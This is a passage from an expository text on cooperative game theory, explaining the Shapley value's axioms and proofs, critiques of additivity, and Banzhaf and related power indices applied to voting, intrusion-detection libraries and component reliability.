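*Advances in Value Theory* (Hart 1990) describes another method, developed by Hart and the economist Andreu Mas-Colell. It assigns every group a number called its potential. The empty group has a potential of 0. For any other group, the method adds the group's worth to the potentials of all the groups that remain when one member leaves, then divides the sum by the number of members. Each firm alone has a potential of 0, so the pairs have 96/2 = 48, 84/2 = 42 and 72/2 = 36. The three firms together have (120 + 48 + 42 + 36)/3 = 82. A member's Shapley value is the amount by which the potential falls when that member leaves. Firm 1 gets 82 − 36 = 46, firm 2 gets 82 − 42 = 40, and firm 3 gets 82 − 48 = 34. The method needs one calculation for each group, and the same potentials give every member's value.

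### Four axioms

The average over orders is easy to understand, but one could imagine other averages. Shapley's case for this one was that it is the only rule with certain properties. In the usual modern version there are four:

- The shares add up to the worth of the whole group (efficiency).
- Two members who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them get equal shares (symmetry, or equal treatment).
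- A member who adds nothing to any group gets nothing (the null player axiom).
- If the worths in one game are the sums of the worths in two others, each member's share is the sum of that member's shares in the other two (additivity).

Serrano points out that the "efficiency" axiom is loosely named. The four companies in the market study would earn 100 as one group but 120 as two separate businesses, so a rule that divides exactly 100 among them satisfies the axiom but is not economically efficient.

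The average over orders has all four properties. Every row of the table adds up to the total, so the averages do too. If two members are interchangeable, swapping their places in an order swaps their contributions, so over all orders their columns have the same average. A member who adds nothing has a column of zeros, so the average is zero. If two games are added together, the contributions in each cell add, and so do the averages.

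For any three of the four axioms, some other rule satisfies them. Splitting the total equally among everybody violates only the null player axiom. Splitting it equally among those who add something to at least one group violates only additivity. Giving each member what they add when members join in one fixed order violates only symmetry, and giving everyone half their Shapley value violates only efficiency.

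### Why no other rule satisfies all four

The proof starts with games for which the axioms allow only one division. In the unanimity game of a group T, a group is worth 1 if it contains every member of T, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying all the worths by a number d gives a game in which players outside T add nothing to any group, so they get nothing. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares. The shares must add up to d, so each member of T gets d divided by the number of members in T.

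Every game is a sum of such games, in exactly one way. To find the parts, begin with single members, whose coefficients are their own worths, and work up through the larger groups:

d(T) = v(T) − the sum of d(R) over all smaller groups R inside T

The firms earn nothing alone, so their individual coefficients are 0 and the pairs' coefficients equal their earnings of 96, 84 and 72. The pair coefficients add up to 252, but the three firms together earn only 120, so the coefficient for all three is −132. The Shapley value splits each group's coefficient equally among its firms.

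| Part | Coefficient | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms 1 and 2 | 96 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| Firms 1 and 3 | 84 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Firms 2 and 3 | 72 | 0 | 36 | 36 |
| All three | −132 | −44 | −44 | −44 |
| Total | 120 | 46 | 40 | 34 |

Additivity implies that the shares in the whole game are the column totals. The argument does not depend on the firms' particular numbers, so at most one rule can satisfy the four axioms. The average over orders satisfies them, so it is the only rule that does.

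Shapley's 1953 theorem concerned superadditive games, and a unanimity game multiplied by −132 is not superadditive. Moving that term to the other side of the equation avoids the problem. The firms' game plus 132 times the unanimity game of all three equals the sum of the three pair games, and all these games are superadditive. Additivity then gives the same shares.

Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that the axioms determine the Shapley value even when they are applied only to the game at hand, its subgames, and the games that one can build from these by adding and subtracting. The three firms therefore don't need to care how a rule treats every game they could have been playing.

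### What the value guarantees

The Shapley value is an average of finitely many numbers, so it exists even when no division satisfies all the conditions for the core. Its existence alone does not guarantee the members any particular payoff.

In a superadditive game, the Shapley value gives each member at least what the member could earn alone. When a member joins a group in such a game, the group's worth rises by at least that amount. Every entry in the member's column of marginal contributions is therefore at least that amount, and so is the average.

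Without superadditivity, this guarantee can fail. The Shapley values of the four companies are about 25.25, 29.42, 29.75 and 15.58. Company 1 could earn 32 on its own, so it would lose nearly 7 by accepting. Its share is lower because it adds 32 when it comes first but only 12 when it joins the other three, and the Shapley value averages its contributions over all orders. Company 4 would also do slightly better alone, with 16.

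For larger groups, the Shapley value is guaranteed to be stable only in special cases. As the previous section showed, it is always in the core of a convex game, where members add more the later they join. In other games it can be unstable even though a stable division exists. For the earlier game whose only stable division is 50, 40 and 30, *The Shapley value* calculates shares of 45, 40 and 35. The first two members would receive 85 together, but they could earn 90 on their own.

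The sale of the painting has a range of stable divisions, all of which give nothing to the buyer who would pay only 50. The Shapley value gives that buyer 8.33, the other buyer 33.33 and the seller 58.33. The lower bidder gets a share because, in one of the six possible orders, that bidder arrives straight after the seller and adds 50. This is a defect if the shares are meant as payments after the sale, since nobody would pay an unsuccessful bidder 8.33, but the figure is a sensible measure of how much a second bidder matters before the sale.

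### The case against additivity

Most people would accept the first three axioms as part of what fair division means, at least when only contributions matter. Additivity is not so obviously appealing. Serrano thinks it has the least normative content of the four and treats it as a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple.

Luce and Raiffa had made a more specific complaint in 1957. They imagined asking an arbiter to settle the game, and objected that members involved in two games at once need not play each as if the other did not exist. Suppose members 2 and 3 can earn 1 together in one game, and members 1 and 2 can earn 1 together in another. In each game the remaining member contributes nothing, so the Shapley values are (0, 1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). In the combined game, the pairs {1, 2} and {2, 3} each earn 1, all three members together earn 2, and every other coalition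 earns nothing. By additivity, the Shapley value of the combined game is (1/2, 1, 1/2).

Members 1 and 3 had no reason to deal with each other in either game alone. In the combined game they can agree to hold out together, which would leave member 2 with nothing. An arbiter might see two sides that need each other and give each side 1, which agrees with the Shapley value. Or the arbiter might see three people who are all needed to earn the 2 and give each 2/3.

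Luce and Raiffa then changed the first game so that only all three members together can earn the 1. In the combined game, members 1 and 2 now earn 1 together, all three earn 2, and any other group earns nothing. Member 3 adds 1 by joining the pair. If the pair counts as one side, member 3 gets half of that 1, and the division is (3/4, 3/4, 1/2). If everyone counts separately, each member gets a third of it, and the division is (5/6, 5/6, 1/3). This time the second argument gives the Shapley value. An arbiter who applies either argument to both games will therefore disagree with the Shapley value in one of them.

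The example is clever, but besides additivity, its two arguments differ over whether partners who bargain together count as one member or two, and the Shapley value depends on that in any case. In the majority game each member gets 1/3, as *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value* (Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari, 2018) points out, but two members who merge into one get the whole unit. If firms 2 and 3 merged, their combined share would rise from 74 to 96. An arbiter who thinks a bloc has formed should count it as one member before computing the value.

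Luce and Raiffa's general point still holds despite this reply. If the shares are supposed to describe what members can expect from real bargaining, adding the expectations from two separate games may give the wrong result, because linking the games may change the bargaining. Luce and Raiffa still said that they would use the Shapley value as arbiters, for lack of an explicit alternative.

Additivity is easier to defend when the two games are alternatives and chance decides which one is played. Hart interprets the axiom to mean that if two games are equally likely, a member's prospect is the average of the two values. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, uses the example of a cricket match in which a team's prospects depend on the toss. The players can calculate their expected shares before the toss, or calculate their shares for winning and for losing it and average those. The axiom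 requires the two answers to agree, which is reasonable because only one of the games is played.

Additivity is also useful in accounting. If the bill for a water plant is the sum of a bill for pipes and a bill for pumps, each town pays the same whether the towns divide one bill or two, so nobody can gain by arguing over how to itemise it. For the same reason, dividing a joint cost directly leads to the same payments as dividing the saving relative to separate costs.

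Additivity can also shorten calculations. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues score an investment portfolio by its expected return minus a multiple of its variance, a measure of how much the return fluctuates. Additivity lets them divide the two parts separately. Each asset's share of the expected return is its own expected return. Its share of the variance is its covariance with the whole portfolio, which measures how much the two move together, so there is no need to go through the groups of assets. A hedge that tends to move against the whole portfolio therefore gets a negative share of the variance.

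### Young's alternative

Young (1982) gave a different answer to the objection in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, and published it as a journal article in 1985. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced additivity and the null player axiom with a single condition. If a member's marginal contribution to every group is at least as large in one game as in another, the member's share must be at least as large too. The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all three conditions. The proof uses only a weaker consequence of the new condition, now usually called marginality, which requires that a member whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same share in both.

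The three-firm game illustrates the proof. The proof starts with the part of the game that involves all three firms, which has coefficient −132, and then adds the other parts back.

| Parts included | Total | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three (−132) | −132 | −44 | −44 | −44 |
| … and firms 1 and 2 (96) | −36 | 4 | 4 | −44 |
| … or instead firms 1 and 3 (84) | −48 | −2 | −44 | −2 |
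| … or both of these pairs | 48 | 46 | 4 | −2 |

In the first row the firms are interchangeable, so they split −132 equally. Adding the part for firms 1 and 2 does not affect what firm 3 contributes to any group, so by marginality firm 3 stays at −44. Firms 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so they split the rest of the total and get 4 each. The third row follows in the same way. In the fourth, firm 2 contributes what it did in the second row and firm 3 what it did in the third, so they get 4 and −2, which leaves 46 for firm 1. The full game adds only the part for firms 2 and 3, which does not change firm 1's contributions, so firm 1 still gets 46. The same steps with the firms' roles exchanged give 40 for firm 2 and 34 for firm 3. The argument does not assume additivity, which follows from the result.

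Young's marginality condition is weaker than the Shapley axioms it replaces. Suppose a member's contributions are the same in games v and w. The member then adds nothing in the game v − w and gets nothing there, so by additivity the member's shares in v and w are equal, as marginality requires.

Marginality is also easier to argue for, because a share that depends on a member's own contributions gives the member a reason to contribute more. This matters when firms or departments can influence the worths. Some rival rules fail even the much weaker condition that no member's share should fall when the total rises and no other worth changes. Young cites Nimrod Megiddo's proof that the nucleolus, a rule that makes the largest objections as small as possible, violates this condition.

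Young's theorem replaces a technical axiom with marginality, but marginality is a strong requirement that people can sensibly disagree about. The last row of the table shows why. If firms 2 and 3 could earn nothing together and the total were only 48, firm 1 would still receive 46, the same as when the total is 120, and the other two would absorb the whole loss. This can be defended because firm 1 adds just as much to each group in both cases, but someone who thinks partners should share bad luck will not be persuaded.

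Basteck and Huettner (2023) instead require that no group can raise its members' total share by shifting worth among its own subgroups or by lowering its own worth. The Shapley value is again the only rule that meets this requirement along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom. This may be the most convincing foundation for people who suspect one another of adjusting the figures.

Small changes in the axioms can also lead to a different rule. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) keeps two axioms fixed. The shares must add up to the total, and when only two members matter, they must gain equally over what each could get alone. The paper then adds one of three versions of a consistency condition, which compares the shares in a game with those in a reduced version of it. One version leads to the Shapley value. Another leads to a rule that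 gives each member what it could get alone and splits the surplus equally, which means 40 each for the three firms. The third leads to a rule that gives each member what it adds to the whole group when joining last and splits the remainder equally, which means 52, 40 and 28. The three versions differ in technical details on which few people have strong views, so being the only rule that satisfies a set of axioms is, by itself, a weak reason to choose it.

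### Checking the result

Checking the total of the shares first catches wrong weights, the most common mistake in a program that sums over groups. For instance, weighting all the groups equally makes the firms' shares add up to 153 instead of 120.

Checking that the shares add up to the total does not reveal a mistyped worth. Suppose somebody types 48 instead of 84 for firms 1 and 3. The shares come out as 40, 52 and 28, which still add up to 120 because every order of joining ends at 120. Comparing members can reveal the error. Interchangeable members must have equal shares, and a member who adds at least as much as another to every group containing neither of them must get at least as large a share. Firms 1 and 2 both add nothing alone, and firm 1 adds 84 to firm 3 while firm 2 adds only 72. Firm 1's share therefore cannot be smaller than firm 2's, so 40 and 52 must be wrong.

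A member who adds nothing to any group should get exactly 0. If the game has no such member, we can add one to test the program. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) lists a general form of this test among the standard axioms: a newcomer who adds the same fixed amount to every group should receive that amount and leave the other shares unchanged. Adding a useless fourth firm raises the number of orders from 6 to 24 and changes all the weights, but the shares should still be 46, 40, 34 and 0. If the program gives anything else, it probably has an error in its weights or in how it looks up the groups.

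Finally, recomputing one share by the other formula can reveal a slip that moves an amount from one member's column to another's without changing the total. The table of orders gives firm 3 a share of 204/6 = 34. In the count by groups, firm 3 adds 0 to the empty group, 84 to firm 1 and 72 to firm 2 (78 on average), and 24 to the two together. The mean of 0, 78 and 24 is also 34. Both calculations use the same worths, so their agreement does not show whether the 84 and the 72 are correct.

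## Computing the Banzhaf index and other power indices

The Shapley value treats members as if they joined one after another. In a vote, everybody decides at roughly the same time, so it isn't obvious what joining third would mean. The Banzhaf index ignores order and averages a member's contributions over groups, counting each group equally. Political scientists call both power indices because they have mostly used them to measure each voter's influence.

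The number of votes is a poor measure of influence. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four districts with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority of the 29 wins. A majority needs two of the first three districts, and any two are enough. The district with 6 votes is therefore as powerful as the one with 12, and the fourth has no power. *Voting power in the Council of the European Union* (Petróczy and Csató, 2023) cites a real case, Steven Brams and Paul Affuso's 1976 finding that Luxembourg's vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Communities could never change a result.

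### Counting swings

A vote is a yes-or-no game, in which every group either wins (worth 1) or loses (worth 0). A swing for a member is a winning group that would lose if that member left. The member adds 1 to such a group and 0 to any other, so both the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices can be calculated by counting swings. Shapley and Shubik applied the Shapley value to voting in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (1954), and the Shapley value of a yes-or-no game is now called the Shapley–Shubik index.

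The raw Banzhaf value is the fraction of the groups of other members to which the member would make the difference. With n members, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such groups, including the empty one:

raw Banzhaf value of i = (number of swings for i) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The normalised Banzhaf index divides a member's swings by the total swings of all members, so the indices add up to 1. Lionel Penrose proposed the raw value in 1946. The lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and the sociologist James Coleman in 1971, so it goes by several names.

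Suppose a company has five shareholders with 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needs 4 of the 7 votes. The large shareholder can win with any one ally, and the four small shareholders can win together. No shareholder has a veto, so the core is empty.

The large shareholder decides the result when one, two or three small shareholders vote for the motion. If none do, its 3 votes are too few, and if all four do, the motion passes without it. It is therefore decisive for 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 of the 16 possible groups of small shareholders, so its raw Banzhaf value is 14/16 = 7/8. A small shareholder decides the result in two cases: when only the large shareholder is in favour, and when only the other three small ones are. Its raw value is 2/16 = 1/8. There are 14 + 4 × 2 = 22 swings (cases where a shareholder decides the result) in all, so the normalised Banzhaf index is 7/11 for the large shareholder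 and 1/11 for each small one.

For the Shapley–Shubik index, the large shareholder is equally likely to be in any of the five positions in the order. It decides the result if it comes second, third or fourth, so its index is 3/5. The small shareholders split the rest, with 1/10 each.

The indices differ because they weight group sizes differently. Six of the 16 groups contain two small shareholders, so pairs make up 6/16 of the Banzhaf average. The Shapley–Shubik index gives every size a weight of 1/5, so the one empty group counts as much as all six pairs together. A member who matters mainly to mid-sized groups therefore scores higher on the Banzhaf index. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) notes that the two indices often have fairly similar values but can behave quite differently.

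### The three firms

Coalitions in the three firms' game earn amounts rather than winning or losing, so the Banzhaf calculation averages each firm's contributions instead of counting its swings. Firm 1's contributions of 0, 96, 84 and 48 average 57. The same calculation gives 51 for firm 2 and 45 for firm 3.

| | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Banzhaf value | 57 | 51 | 45 | 153 |
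| Rescaled to 120 | 44.7 | 40 | 35.3 | 120 |
| Shapley value | 46 | 40 | 34 | 120 |

The firms cannot use the raw values as payments, since the values add up to more than the 120 available. The total is too high because a firm adds most when it joins exactly one other firm, and that case has a weight of 1/2 in the Banzhaf average but only 1/3 in the Shapley value. In some other games, the total is too low. If a prize of 1 required all three firms, each firm would make the difference to one of the four groups it could join (counting the empty group), and the raw values would add up to 3/4.

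Multiplying the raw values by 120/153 makes them add up to 120. In this example, the rescaled shares are slightly closer together than the Shapley values. Each firm's raw value exceeds its Shapley value by 11. In any three-member game, this difference is the same for every member, so the two measures always rank the members in the same order. With four or more members, the rankings can differ.

### One function that gives both

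Guillermo Owen found a single function from which one can calculate both measures. Suppose that each firm joins the venture with its own probability, independently of the others, and write these probabilities as x₁, x₂ and x₃. The expected earnings are then

h(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 96x₁x₂ + 84x₁x₃ + 72x₂x₃ − 132x₁x₂x₃

The four numbers are the coefficients from the earlier table that split the firms' game into parts. If every probability is 0 or 1, the function gives the worth of the group that joins. For example, it gives 120 when all three probabilities are 1. Owen called h the multilinear extension of the game because it extends the list of worths to probabilities between 0 and 1, and no probability is raised to a power higher than one.

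The slope of h in x₁ measures how fast expected earnings rise as firm 1 becomes more likely to join. This is what firm 1 adds, on average, to a random group of the others:

slope for firm 1 = 96x₂ + 84x₃ − 132x₂x₃

Now give all the firms the same probability t. The slope becomes 180t − 132t². At t = 1/2, each of the other firms is as likely to be in as out, so all groups of them are equally likely, and the slope is the raw Banzhaf value: 90 − 33 = 57. The Shapley value is the average of the slope as t runs from 0 to 1:

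∫₀¹ (180t − 132t²) dt = 90 − 44 = 46

This average is the Shapley value because averaging over t is the same as averaging over the orders in which the firms could arrive. If each firm arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1, every order is equally likely. When firm 1 arrives at moment t, each of the others has already arrived with probability t.

For the large shareholder, the slope is the probability that some but not all of the small shareholders are in favour, 1 − (1 − t)⁴ − t⁴. At t = 1/2 it is 7/8, and its average is 1 − 1/5 − 1/5 = 3/5. When the slope is linear in t, its average equals its value at the midpoint, so the two measures agree. This happens in the graph games mentioned earlier, whose worths come only from links between pairs.

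### The power to block and the power to act

Suppose the five shareholders raise the number of votes needed to pass a motion from 4 to 5. The four small shareholders can no longer win without the large one, so it now has a veto. The core is no longer empty, and its only division gives the large shareholder everything.

| Large shareholder | 4 votes needed | 5 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Swings | 14 | 11 |
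| Shapley–Shubik index | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Normalised Banzhaf index | 7/11 (0.64) | 11/23 (0.48) |
| Swings ÷ winning groups | 14/16 (0.88) | 11/11 (1) |
| Swings ÷ losing groups | 14/16 (0.88) | 11/21 (0.52) |
| Core | Empty | All to the large shareholder |

The Shapley–Shubik index is the same in both columns because the large shareholder still decides the result from three positions, now the third, fourth and fifth. The normalised Banzhaf index falls, although the large shareholder has gained a veto. So neither index shows whether the core is empty.

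The fourth and fifth rows show two measures that Coleman proposed in 1971. The power to prevent action is the fraction of winning groups that a member could defeat by leaving, so it equals 1 exactly when the member has a veto. The power to initiate action is the fraction of losing groups that a member could turn into winners by joining. Raising the threshold increases the large shareholder's power to prevent action and reduces its power to initiate action. The normalised Banzhaf index cannot separate these two effects, because rescaling either measure to add up to 1 across members gives that index.

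A government with a veto may still have little control. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund, where important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them. Leech (2002), in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*, warns against treating this veto as complete control, which would also require being able to get its own proposals passed.

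Coleman's third measure, the proportion of all possible groups that win, describes the voting body instead of its members. For the five shareholders, it is 16/32 with the lower threshold and 11/32 with the higher one. Petróczy and Csató calculate it for the Council of the European Union, where most decisions need the support of 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the population. Only 13.2 per cent of the groups of states can pass a proposal. Different thresholds could raise this to 20.8 per cent without changing any country's Shapley–Shubik index by as much as 3.5 per cent of its current value. A Franco-German working group has proposed setting both thresholds at 60 per cent, which would make decisions considerably harder and strongly favour small countries.

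### Indices that count fewer groups

Banzhaf's index credits a member for every swing, however many other members were also indispensable to the same group. Three later indices use other rules:

- The Johnston index (1978) divides the credit for a group equally among all the members whose departure would make it lose. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) lists it, with the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, among the measures used to analyse corporate control.
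- The Deegan–Packel index counts only minimal winning groups, which lose if any member leaves, and divides the credit for each of them equally among its members.
- Manfred Holler's public good index counts how many minimal winning groups a member belongs to and rescales the counts to add up to 1. Holler does not divide the credit within a group, on the grounds that everybody in a winning group enjoys the whole of a public good.

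With 4 votes needed, the five shareholders have five minimal winning groups: the large shareholder with any one of the small ones, and the four small ones together.

| Index | Large shareholder | Each small shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Johnston | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Normalised Banzhaf | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Shapley–Shubik | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Deegan–Packel | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Public good | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The Johnston index is high because the large shareholder is the only indispensable member in 10 of its 14 swings. The other two new indices leave out those ten groups because they contain unneeded members.

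Counting only minimal winning groups can give a smaller party a higher index than a larger one. In the parliament with parties of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 seats, where 51 seats form a majority, the party with 20 seats belongs to two minimal winning groups, one with the largest party and one with the three smallest. Each party with 15 seats belongs to three. The public good index is 2/15 for the party with 20 seats and 3/15 for a party with 15. The Deegan–Packel index also gives the smaller party more. People who believe that only minimal groups form can defend these numbers, but the party with 20 seats would be hard to convince. Under the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices, a member with more votes never gets less than a member with fewer.

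### Software libraries that detect intruders

Programs that watch a network for intruders load libraries of known attacks. Each library uses computing resources, so an operator may not be able to load all of them. Zhu and Başar (2011), in *Indices of Power in Optimal IDS Default Configuration*, use power indices to rank the libraries. They describe an intrusion as a sequence of steps, and each library recognises some of those steps. A set of libraries wins if together they recognise at least a chosen fraction of the steps, 3/5 in the paper's example.

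The first sequence has five steps. Library 1 recognises two of them, libraries 2 and 3 recognise one each, and no library recognises the last. A set of libraries wins if it recognises at least three steps, so the winning sets are libraries 1 and 2, libraries 1 and 3, and all three. Library 1 has three swings and the others have one each, so the normalised Banzhaf indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, as in the paper. In a random order, library 1 completes a winning set unless it comes first, so its Shapley value is 2/3, and the others get 1/6 each.

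The paper gives Shapley values of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which add up to 2/3. Its summary table gives 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 for the same sequence, which add up to 5/6. Both versions must be wrong, because all three libraries together win and the shares must therefore add up to 1. The second version also gives different shares to libraries 2 and 3, which are interchangeable in this sequence. The 1/3 for library 1 may come from an incomplete count of its swings, which have weights of 1/6 for each of the two pairs and 1/3 for the full set. Leaving out either the two pairs or the full set gives 1/3.

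Zhu and Başar then consider four sequences and a fourth library. The table gives the correct Shapley values.

| Sequence | Steps | Recognised by libraries 1, 2, 3, 4 | Shapley values | Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0 | All to library 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | All to library 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0 | Any split between 1 and 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2, 1, 2, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | Empty |

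Library 1 is a veto member in the first three sequences. The core is empty only in the last sequence, where any two of the first three libraries are enough. This is the majority game again, although library 2 recognises only half as many steps as each of the others.

An operator can combine the sequences by averaging the values, weighting each sequence by how often it occurs. If all four sequences are equally common, the averages are 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0. An operator who has room for two libraries would load libraries 1 and 2, which together reach the threshold in every sequence. Zhu and Başar recommend the same pair, so the misprint doesn't affect their advice.

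Averaged Banzhaf indices depend on whether the rescaling is done before or after averaging. Zhu and Başar rescale the index within each sequence and then average, which gives library 1 a score of 0.61. Averaging the raw values first and then rescaling gives 0.58. They justify their formula by the linearity of Owen's function, but that argument applies only to the raw values. Both methods give the same ranking in this example, but anyone comparing scores across studies should check which method each study used.

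### Components that can fail

Reliability engineers developed the same two measures separately. A machine works or fails depending on which of its components work, so it is a yes-or-no game whose members are its components. If the components fail independently, Owen's function h is the probability that the machine works, given each component's reliability.

Birnbaum's importance measure, from the late 1960s, is the slope of this function, or how much the machine's reliability improves per unit of improvement in one component. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) calculates it for three components with reliabilities of 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. If the machine needs all three, the importances are 0.9504, 0.912 and 0.9405, and the least reliable component matters most. If any one of them is enough, the importances are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005,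 and the most reliable component matters most, because it is most often the only one still working.

Designers often don't know the component reliabilities yet. Setting each one to 1/2 gives Birnbaum's structural importance, which is the raw Banzhaf value. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) treats the version with known reliabilities as a weighted Banzhaf index.

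Richard Barlow and Frank Proschan proposed a different measure in 1975, the probability that a given component's failure is the one that stops the machine. If the components' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution, every order of failure is equally likely. Reversing an order of failure gives an order of joining, in which the component that stopped the machine completes a winning group. The Barlow–Proschan importance in this case is therefore the Shapley–Shubik index. If lifetimes depend on each other, for instance because one component overheats its neighbour, the two can differ. *On the extensions of Barlow-Proschan importance index and system signature* (2011) gives the conditions under which they agree for every machine.

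Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, analyze a system with two parallel lines of two components each, joined in the middle by a fifth component, the bridge. Current can flow along either line, or start on one, cross the bridge and finish on the other. The bridge matters only when one component works on each line, at opposite ends, and the other two have failed. If every component works with probability t, the probability of this is 2t²(1 − t)², which averages 1/15 as t runs from 0 to 1. The average for each of the other four components is 7/30, and the five averages add up to 1. At t = 1/2, the probability that a component matters is 1/8 for the bridge and 3/8 for each of the others.

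Birnbaum's measure is more useful for deciding which component to improve. Barlow and Proschan's suits a repair team deciding what to inspect first after a breakdown or which spare parts to keep.

In *Sharing Rewards in Cooperative Connectivity Games*, Bachrach, Porat and Rosenschein (2014) study computer networks whose servers have different owners. They use the indices to find the servers whose failure would do the most damage and to divide the revenue from keeping the network connected. They prove that calculating either index is #P-complete in general, meaning it is as hard as any problem of counting solutions. They can calculate both quickly if the network is a tree, which has only one route between any two servers.

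### Independent voters or a shared mood

In 1977, Philip Straffin described two models of voting, which Petróczy and Csató use to choose between the Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik indices. In both models, a voter's power is the probability that the voter decides the result. In the independence model, each voter's chance of saying yes is a separate random number between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to every voter tossing a coin, and it leads to the raw Banzhaf value. In the homogeneity model, all voters have the same chance of saying yes, a single random number that measures how acceptable the proposal is. This leads to the Shapley–Shubik index.

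The choice makes a large difference in the example of the five shareholders. If the four small shareholders vote independently, each equally likely to vote for or against, they all vote the same way with probability 2/16, so the large shareholder decides the result with probability 7/8. If they instead tend to vote alike, so that the number in favour is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, they all vote the same way with probability 2/5, and the large shareholder's probability of deciding the result falls to 3/5.

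Petróczy and Csató choose the Shapley–Shubik index for the Council because they think governments' preferences resemble each other. They also cite a 2018 model by Sascha Kurz and colleagues in which proposals lie along a line, such as a level of spending, and each country's delegate votes for the position of its median voter. The delegate who completes the majority, counting along the line, decides. Although the positions are independent across countries, each delegate's chance of being decisive approaches the Shapley–Shubik index in a large council.

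Coleman rejected the use of voter orderings because he saw little reason to think of voters as joining a coalition one at a time. He also objected that the Shapley–Shubik index gives each very small or very large group far more weight than a medium-sized one. The first objection is somewhat weaker when the options lie along a line, but it is strong when a council votes on unrelated bills.

### When two members merge

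The raw Banzhaf value has a property that the Shapley value lacks. If two members merge into one, the merged member's raw value is the sum of their separate values. Take any group T that contains neither of them. Member i can join T before or after j, and so can j join T before or after i. Half the sum of these four contributions is

½ × {[v(T, i) − v(T)] + [v(T, i, j) − v(T, j)] + [v(T, j) − v(T)] + [v(T, i, j) − v(T, i)]} = v(T, i, j) − v(T)

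which is exactly what the merged member adds to T. Firms 2 and 3 have raw values of 51 and 45. After a merger, they add 72 on their own and 120 when they join firm 1, and the average is 96, the same as 51 + 45. Their Shapley values rise from a total of 74 to 96. In 1988, Ehud Lehrer based a set of axioms for the Banzhaf value on what happens when two members merge.

The property is of limited use for dividing money, because a merger can change the other players' raw values. Firm 1's raw value falls from 57 to 24, since it now adds nothing on its own and 48 when it joins the merged firm. When the values are rescaled to sum to 120, firms 2 and 3 together get 75.3 before the merger and 96 after it, so they gain from merging under the normalised index too.

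No rule that divides the full total, treats identical members equally and gives nothing to a member who adds nothing can avoid this problem entirely. In the majority game, any such rule raises two members' combined share from 2/3 to 1 when they merge. Whether a member can gain by registering twice instead is a question about getting a division accepted.

### Dividing a sum or ranking the members

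The Shapley value is better for dividing a fixed sum because its payments add up to that sum without rescaling. It is also additive, so each member receives the same total whether the group divides several sums separately or together. Rescaling the Banzhaf values destroys this additivity, so the payments can depend on whether the members divide costs or savings, as later examples of shared facilities show.

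Adding two yes-or-no games can give a group a worth of 2, so additivity needs a different form for votes. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) lists the usual replacement, the transfer axiom. Take two voting rules, such as the Council's conditions on states and on population. A member's index under the first rule plus its index under the second must equal its index when a proposal has to meet both conditions plus its index when either is enough. The Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies this axiom, sums to 1 across members, treats interchangeable members equally and gives nothing to members who never matter. The raw Banzhaf value also satisfies the transfer axiom, but it doesn't sum to 1, and normalising it so that it does violates the axiom.

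Whether the values add up to the total matters less if the aim is only to rank the members or to say how often each one is decisive. The raw Banzhaf value is a probability that is easy to interpret, and it may be easier to estimate when the worths are noisy. The choice of index can still change the ranking. Suppose the detection system for the first sequence also includes a backup tool that does an unrelated job worth 0.7, whatever else the operator loads. The tool's Shapley value and raw Banzhaf value are both 0.7. Library 1 ranks below the tool by Shapley value, at 2/3, but above it by raw Banzhaf value, at 3/4.

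Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover draw a similar distinction for votes. The Shapley–Shubik index measures power as a share in a prize, and the Banzhaf index measures power as influence over the result. Parties bargaining over ministries are dividing a prize, but members voting on a clean-air law are not, because everybody gets the same air. Coleman thought the second kind of vote was far more common, and he complained that the 1 that stands for a win is only a label, not an amount the winners can share. Leech reports that Felsenthal and Machover were sceptical of power as a share in a prize. The three firms have an actual sum to divide, so their case does not depend on that idea.

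### Tests on real votes

Gelman and colleagues tested the coin-tossing assumption on election results. If voters tossed coins, the winner's margin, as a fraction of the votes, would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5. Large states would therefore have much closer elections than small ones. In state results of American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16. The exponents for American legislative elections and European national elections were also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

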